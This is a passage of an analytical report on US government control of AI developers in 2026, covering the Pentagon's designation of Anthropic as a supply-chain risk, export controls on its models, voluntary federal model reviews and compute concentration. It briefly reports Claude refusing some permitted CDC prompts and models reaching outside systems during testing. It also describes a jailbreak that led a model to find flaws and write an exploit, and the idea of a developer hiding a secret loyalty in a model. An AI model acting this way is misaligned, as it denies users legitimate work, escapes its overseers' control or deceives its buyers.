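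The agencies did not stay united. On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to defend computer systems with its new model, Mythos. Ten days later, Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. Around then, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had Mythos. A court had suspended Trump's ban by that time, but its order did not require any agency to adopt a new Anthropic product. The agencies seem to have wanted the model enough to deal with a company the president had told them to stop using.

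### What the other developers did

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, on classified systems for all lawful purposes, so Hegseth had at least one willing replacement for Anthropic when he met Amodei. The agreement became public on 23 February, the day before the meeting.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within about a day of Trump's ban. It claimed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resembled the exceptions Anthropic had just lost its contracts over. OpenAI said its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

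Endrias and Rozenshtein report doubts about that. On one reading of the published wording, OpenAI had accepted "all lawful use" and only listed existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government can change. OpenAI replied that its contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing. It also planned to run the models on its own cloud systems with its own safety filters, and to keep security-cleared staff involved, which would give it some technical control over use that Anthropic did not have. In early March, after criticism from customers and some of its own staff, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

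In late April, Google signed a classified agreement that, according to press reports, allowed its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included a statement that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Without a veto, that statement is much weaker than Anthropic's prohibition.

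On 1 May the Pentagon listed seven companies that had agreed to put their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a young developer of open models. The list did not include Anthropic. Oracle joined the seven soon afterwards.

Several of these companies, or people who worked for them, supported Anthropic in other ways. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had received. Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, filed a brief in support of Anthropic in San Francisco. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists Anthropic's supporters in a second case, in Washington, including OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, retired military officers, 149 former judges and four large technology trade associations.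 By late April nobody had filed a brief in that court in support of the government.

A company loses very little by filing a brief compared with giving up a contract. None of Anthropic's main competitors is known to have turned down Pentagon work in solidarity. Microsoft was on the May list despite its brief, so the Pentagon was not punishing everyone who took Anthropic's side.

Relations between the two largest rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, got worse. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo's tone. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The two companies had nearly the same stated limits and might have bargained jointly, but they spent the first week of the dispute attacking each other.

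### Did the Pentagon lose anything?

Anthropic's refusal mostly shifted ordinary classified work to its rivals. Three of the four companies that held the 2025 awards agreed to terms the Pentagon found acceptable, and it needed only one to do so.

The government did lose some time replacing Claude. Officials gave themselves about six months to remove it from military systems, which suggests replacing it was not easy. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement. Staff also had to test new models and rebuild the software that depended on Claude. The government may have ended up with a worse product for some tasks, but no public evidence shows how much worse.

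It is less clear whether another developer now supplies AI for the two uses that Anthropic refused, because that depends on secret operations and on how officials interpret contracts that the public has seen only in part. Anthropic said its restrictions had not affected a single mission, so it may have refused things the Pentagon was not yet doing. If OpenAI's red lines are as firm as it claims, the two largest developers both refused to allow mass surveillance, and the Pentagon would have to turn to Google or xAI for it. If they are not, Anthropic's refusal denied the government only the use of Claude, since the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models instead.

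One developer's refusal may have improved the terms its rivals got. OpenAI negotiated while the press was reporting heavily on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it tightened its contract's wording after customers complained. It might have asked for similar limits anyway. But a single refusal made the question of limits public, and OpenAI then had to explain its own contract. That is closer to the benefit that supporters of having many developers expect from exposure than to a power to block the work.

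The demand was easy to expose, though, because Hegseth had published his memorandum, the negotiations concerned unclassified contract terms, and Anthropic could describe its objections without revealing a secret.

The universities' response to the 2025 compact suggested that organisations resist better when they all receive the same public demand at the same time. The AI developers also received the same public demand at the same time, but most of them accepted it. One likely reason is that Anthropic's refusal left classified work for its competitors to take, whereas no other university gained business from MIT's refusal. Publishing a demand may do little to unite organisations that gain from each other's refusals.

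Fear of punishment may also have mattered, but the order of events limits how much it can explain. xAI agreed before the government had done anything to Anthropic, and OpenAI had been negotiating before the ban. Google signed two months later, when it could see what had happened to Anthropic after it refused.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon had a better case than Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts suggested. Unlike Amodei, the people who make the rules on surveillance and weapons are elected. If one supplier may forbid a lawful military operation because of its values, another supplier whose values the public likes much less may do the same. Armed forces also plan around their equipment, so they need to know before a war whether it will work.

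Michael complained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic said it had never believed that a private company should be involved in operational decisions, and that its two limits concerned broad areas of use. Both accounts could be true. A company might offer an emergency exception as a concession, and an officer might take it to mean that he must call the company for permission during a battle.

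A supplier's restrictions also got in an agency's way on a small scale in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Nothing in the court record suggests the agency thought the restrictions were malicious. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an army might not have time to wait for a fix.

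Endrias and Rozenshtein think the designation was unlawful, but they accept that a supplier with sole authority to restrict uses during a military operation creates a single point of failure. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier it relies on for critical missions.

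These are all good reasons to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never denied that the Pentagon could. The lawsuits are about whether the government could go further and formally label the company a security risk.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth used two statutes that let officials exclude a company from procurement on security grounds. Congress passed the first in 2010, out of concern that a global supply chain left the Pentagon's computer systems open to attack. The second is part of a 2018 law passed amid worries about foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei.

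| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Sensitive national security systems | An agency's information technology more broadly |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Warning to the company | None required | Normally 30 days and a chance to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
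| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, with a request for rehearing pending |

Before 2026, officials had publicly used these powers only once that Endrias and Rozenshtein could find, in a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The order covered only intelligence contracts. No American company was known to have received a designation.

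Neither statute authorizes the Pentagon to forbid its contractors from doing unrelated private business with a designated company. Under section 3252, it can tell a contractor not to use a supplier on a national security system. If an aircraft manufacturer uses Claude both in a secret targeting system and to answer questions about staff holidays, the Pentagon can prohibit only the first use, but Hegseth's announcement covered both.

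Because the government designated Anthropic under two statutes, the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and winning against one left the other in force.

### The case in San Francisco

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, less than four weeks after the ban. But her injunction only restored the situation before 27 February, so the Pentagon could still stop using Claude and hire other developers if it followed the ordinary rules.

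On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had retreated from its original explanation, given in Michael's March memorandum, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can alter it only by supplying a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

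Lin then had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The company first had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Officials' own statements made the motive easy to show. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

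The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused without speaking publicly, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the record contained no discussion of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first, that the company was not the kind of threat Congress had in mind, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' private dealings with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for a few agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

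This reasoning protects a developer that speaks out better than one that only refuses. Anthropic won its free-speech claim because it had argued in public and officials had complained about it. A developer that refused the same terms privately and received the same designation could still argue that the Pentagon had misread the statute, but it would have little evidence that anyone had punished it for speaking.

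### The case in Washington

Anthropic did worse in the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges to section 4713 designations directly. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during a war. MeriTalk reported that, in the meantime, defence contractors could not use Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts.

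At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked about the danger of relying on a model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson criticised the Pentagon. Anthropic's lawyer said a government unhappy with a model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June, so Anthropic filed a second challenge to bring the new decision before the court as well (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

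The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for its contractors. He was not openly defying Lin, because her August ruling did not affect this designation. But the difference between the two statutes may not have mattered much to a contractor choosing an AI model.

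On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). They feared what the company might build into its next model, not what it could do to the one already installed.

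The two courts were applying different words, "adversary" and "person", and only the second easily describes a San Francisco company. The meaning of "manipulate" mattered too, because a developer shapes its model's behaviour whenever it trains one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary, when Congress's discussions of the law point to a narrower purpose. If the majority is right, an agency might be able to exclude any developer whose values it distrusts, since every developer can train its values into a model without the buyer noticing.

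The fear has some basis, since a developer could hide a secret loyalty in the same way. One remedy is to buy from several developers, and the Pentagon did. But it also removed the supplier that had disagreed with it most openly, so the remaining suppliers may differ less in their willingness to disagree with it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has overturned rulings by three-judge panels that favoured the executive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one. In late November the request was still pending, and the two sides had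 announced no settlement. Anthropic was still barred from Pentagon work, but Lin had struck down the wider ban on its business with other agencies and on contractors' private dealings with it.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These are the company's own estimates, and it had a reason to make the harm look large. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

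The worst of this did not happen, partly because Lin issued the injunction so soon. Even a loss of $5 billion would have equalled only about three weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate. Anthropic's growth does not prove that the measures were harmless, because the company might have grown faster without them and the broadest ban was in force for less than a month.

A performer that depended mainly on government money would have been in a very different position. The performer with a $400 million reserve and 80% federal funding could last three months after a cutoff. If all its federal money had come from the Pentagon, and the Pentagon had kept paying through the six-month phase-out and then stopped, the reserve would have run out in late November, with the request for rehearing still undecided. Winning in San Francisco would not have saved it, because Lin never ordered the Pentagon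 to buy anything. Such a performer could at least have told the Washington judges that its financial harm was not "contained", and they might have been more willing to suspend the designation.

Its managers would have known all this in February, and many in their position would probably have signed. Anthropic's leaders also had reasons to refuse that other companies may lack. They told the court that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and much of their reputation with staff and customers depends on safety. One refusal by an unusually rich company with an unusual mission is weak evidence of how often other companies would refuse, especially if the request were secret or the government paid for most of their work.

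## Federal control over the release of AI models in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model it was paying for. In June 2026, officials also began to influence when developers released new models and to whom, even when no agency was the customer. Anthropic can do without federal contracts only as long as it is allowed to serve everyone else.

### Executive Order 14409

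President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It deals mainly with the risk that advanced models will help attackers break into computer systems. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests and a voluntary review framework.

The tests measure a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, such as a company that runs critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners.

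The order says that nothing in its section on AI models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. Another clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Officials remain free to use powers they hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

Because the tests are secret, a developer may be unable to check whether officials held a rival's model to the same threshold. Biden's reporting requirement, by contrast, had published thresholds.

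### An export-control order against two models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as a new use of export controls.

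The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and cloud suppliers, had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company obeyed, but argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

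Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials believed the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning. They also worried that it had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

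Amazon also builds AI models, so this was partly a case of one developer finding a weakness in another's product, as supporters of having several projects hope will happen. But the warning reached officials who could shut the product down within days. Developers that check one another and report their findings to the government may also give it reasons to act against them one at a time.

Anthropic was in a poor position to fight the restrictions. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which many recipients of cancelled grants sued. The company had also filed confidentially for a share offering a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Investors would not have welcomed a long dispute over its best models. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt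 with their concerns.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. He wrote that a licence was "no longer required", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

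In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. So an order about two models gave officials a continuing say over models Anthropic had not yet built. Fortune reported that Lutnick said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could cover much more than cybersecurity.

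Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique Amazon had found. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It also promised staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, but the company still gave resources to the government, much as Columbia and Cornell gave it money in their settlements.

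### OpenAI's list of approved customers

OpenAI received no order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, the company announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model, but offered it only to customers the government had cleared. OpenAI said it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. The Stack reported that about 20 partners had access at first.

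OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default". Altman wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay may have made little difference to OpenAI, because it was already planning two more weeks of human testing before the full launch.

But OpenAI also knew about the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how that order affects other companies' compliance. On 21 July Google said that it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

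Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the emerging system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics also pointed out that without published criteria or a way to appeal, a company could not easily show that officials had treated it worse than a competitor.

### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also called for a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate how they find software flaws and release fixes. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. CNBC then reported that the programme would also decide who could use the most powerful models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Anthropic would need approval for its partners in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI for its partners in Daybreak, a similar programme.

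A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases, that companies take part voluntarily, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", as Quartz reported.

CNBC relied on one or two anonymous people for its account, and no public record shows Gold Eagle rejecting a partner. The official's statement was also accurate about the executive order, which requires nothing of developers. The statement is harder to reconcile with the events of June, when Lutnick chose which institutions could use Mythos 5 and officials vetted OpenAI's customers. A developer deciding in July whether to ignore a request would have had to guess whether the Commerce Department would turn it into an order.

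### A review framework the public cannot read

Officials finished a draft of the voluntary framework around the August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies attended. The administration decided not to publish the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

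*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies.

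Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. A developer that disliked the review could therefore publish its weights, and no official could recall them. But the developer would lose much of its income from selling access, and some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

Nolan also cites an Axios report that a developer's employees would have only limited access to the model during the review. That could reduce the risk of theft, or stop a company from using a dangerous model internally before anyone had checked it. It could also leave officials with a powerful new model for a month while few of the people who understand it could see how officials used it. If there were five developers, the government would have this access to all five companies' models. What officials could do with them would depend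 largely on limits that the executive order mentions but does not specify.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, so a ban on sharing could remove a check by people who do not answer to the president.

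At least six large companies had heard the terms by then, and ten weeks later none had published them. Employees or officials had leaked parts to journalists, so the framework did not stay completely secret among so many recipients. The companies had little reason to defy the White House over a document they had accepted, so their silence is only weak evidence that they would also conceal misconduct.

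### An accord drafted by a chief executive

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the work. The companies would also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

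The accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". Scott Kupor, a federal official who helps lead the administration's AI task force, thinks audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, and the president doesn't control those lawsuits. But the auditors would report to the company's board, and the accord doesn't appear to require anyone to publish what they find.

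Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the Trump AI accord, although it looked like a directive from the president to the whole industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives. Administration officials also helped shape the text before the lunch at which the executives agreed to it.

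The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants slower development of the most advanced AI, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Because the text was so weak, the six signatures may show only that it asked for little that any signatory opposed.

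Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Neither company is known to have suffered for it by early December. The two companies may have seen the accord as a matter for the leading model developers, though Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, did sign. Declining a pledge with no penalties is also much easier than refusing an order, so their not signing is little evidence of how they would respond to one.

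### The Super Intelligence Force

Within weeks, officials began work on a firmer arrangement based on the accord. Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

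The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton will help run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

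Michael said in an October interview that he would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. After June, the threat was credible. Because Michael sits on the task force, a company that declined to use his reporting system, or reported very little through it, could reasonably wonder whether its next model would be treated as Fable 5 was.

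The reporting system may well be useful. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached outside systems during testing, and a government that hears of such incidents early can warn other companies. But an official who receives the reports and can also recommend an export ban has wide discretion over which incidents to treat as serious.

### How alike the developers behaved

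| Developer and date | Request | Legal force | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June | Keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding order | Withdrew both models for everyone and objected publicly |
| Anthropic, late June | Cooperate on future models and report misuse | Condition for lifting the order | Agreed |
| OpenAI, June | Limit GPT-5.6 Sol to cleared customers | None | Agreed, but opposed a permanent arrangement |
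| Google, July | Early government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber | None known | Gave access before release |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, August | Follow the unpublished framework | None | Agreed, according to press reports |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, September | Sign the accord | None | Signed |
| Amazon and Microsoft, September | Sign the accord | None | Attended without signing |

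No leading developer is known to have refused to let the government examine a new model. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that by October the voluntary reviews had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curi does not mention reviews of models from Meta or xAI, so whether those two developers took part is unknown.

All three developers agreed, but this is weaker evidence of a common pressure than it may seem. Had they decided independently, all three would have agreed 73% of the time if each had a 90% chance of agreeing, but only 12.5% of the time if each had a 50% chance. The record therefore suggests that the developers were generally willing, but it can't show whether one threat made them all willing or each had its own reasons. Nor can anyone estimate the correlation between their decisions, since they all gave the same answer.

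### Reasons of their own

The developers did have their own reasons to cooperate, since a company that already believes its model could help criminals break into banks doesn't need a threat to let the NSA test it. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen to restrict their most powerful cybersecurity models to selected partners before officials became involved in choosing those partners. Both had also agreed earlier to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before release. Even while protesting the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

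The companies objected to officials choosing their customers, recalling products without written evidence, and working without published rules. They went along with those things too, which is better evidence of government leverage. Anthropic clearly acted under compulsion. OpenAI's case is less certain, since it may have expected a short delay to win it a smoother process later. Quartz reported that OpenAI accepted the restricted list only after federal officials pressed it to delay the release.

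A better test would be a government request that served none of the developers' own purposes, such as one for early access to a model with no unusual cyber abilities, or for the removal of a named company from a customer list. No such request is publicly known. If the government made one through a confidential review, outsiders might not find out.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed what the government had asked them to do in June. Anthropic announced the order the evening it arrived and disputed the reasons for it, and OpenAI mentioned the request in its launch announcement. The companies could hardly have said nothing, because customers would have noticed a missing model, but they could have said less. Their response fits the pattern of the Pentagon dispute, in which a developer could make a government demand public more easily than it could get the demand dropped.

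### When officials disagree

The executive branch was less united on AI than an idealized single funder would be. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight of new models, while Sacks and Michael worried about slowing developers down. Kupor, however, insisted that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win.

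Companies used these divisions in May, when the White House was drafting an earlier version of the executive order. Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to put the draft on hold, according to Semafor. They succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office already shared their view. The draft would have created some oversight of powerful models but no formal licensing system. OpenAI supported the draft, so the developers did not act as a bloc.

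Trump signed an order a few weeks later anyway, with voluntary reviews and the clause ruling out a licence. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that each proposal for a binding review became a voluntary one. By September, officials were considering two possible regulators, and industry would have run either one.

Yet the divisions did not protect Anthropic on 12 June. They seem to help companies most when a policy needs broad agreement inside the government, and least when one department can act alone. If a new rule needs the support of four senior officials, and each independently has a 30% chance of blocking it, the rule has a 24% chance of passing. If each of the four could instead punish a developer alone, and each independently had a 10% chance of wanting to, there would be a 34% chance that at least one would do so.

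This may also explain how Michael could be wary of regulation and still threaten to use export controls. A published rule restricts officials as well as companies, because a developer that meets it can ask officials not to interfere. In June, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to every leading developer, perhaps partly because it has suffered most from officials' discretion.

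Congress could pass a statute giving developers the notice and route to court that they lacked in June. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argued in August that oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The revised bill had not become law by early December. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). But that department recalled Fable 5, and the regulator would work under its secretary, whom the president can dismiss.

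### Influence from companies to the president

The May draft and the September accord both show that companies can influence the government that is supposed to control them. In August Trump called Zuckerberg, who raised objections to a proposed national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to run the regulator should share Trump's light-touch approach, but he did not ask Trump to drop the idea.

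That advice might have reduced the regulator's demands on Meta, but it would also have given the president more control over the regulator, including its enforcement of other rules. A later president, or the same one after a change of mind, could use that control against every developer, including Meta.

OpenAI also seems to have received special treatment. Semafor reported that the White House had given it a "green light" to seek AI regulation from the states, although Trump had earlier signed an order threatening states that passed laws he disliked. Such favours depend on good relations with officials, and smaller developers complained that they were excluded from discussions in August.

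Executives with this kind of access can privately warn a president that an order is foolish, and may stop it before anyone outside hears of it. They may also know more than most people about what the White House wants from AI companies. But they have more to lose by publicly accusing the White House, so the developers most able to change a bad request may be among the least likely to expose one.

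## Measurements of how far AI developers share computing suppliers

In June the Commerce Department halted two of Anthropic's models by writing to Anthropic. Officials could instead have gone to its compute providers, which supply the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. A few large providers serve most of the leading developers, and some also compete with those developers.

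### Who supplies whom

The research group Epoch AI measures computing in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The estimates below are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are rough. Google DeepMind's, for example, ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

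| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Main data-centre hosts in 2026 | Main chip designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Google, Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Amazon, Google, Nvidia, AMD |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Meta, with some rented capacity | Nvidia, AMD |
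| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX | Nvidia |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Together they used 2.9 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents in the table, so other companies owned nearly half of the computing used by the five developers. OpenAI has looked for more suppliers, and in autumn 2025 it announced a $38 billion deal to rent computing from Amazon and agreements with AMD and Broadcom for chips.

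Anthropic has added computing suppliers even faster. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI built for its own models. Anthropic's suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its investors, customers and competitors, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

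### Measuring the concentration

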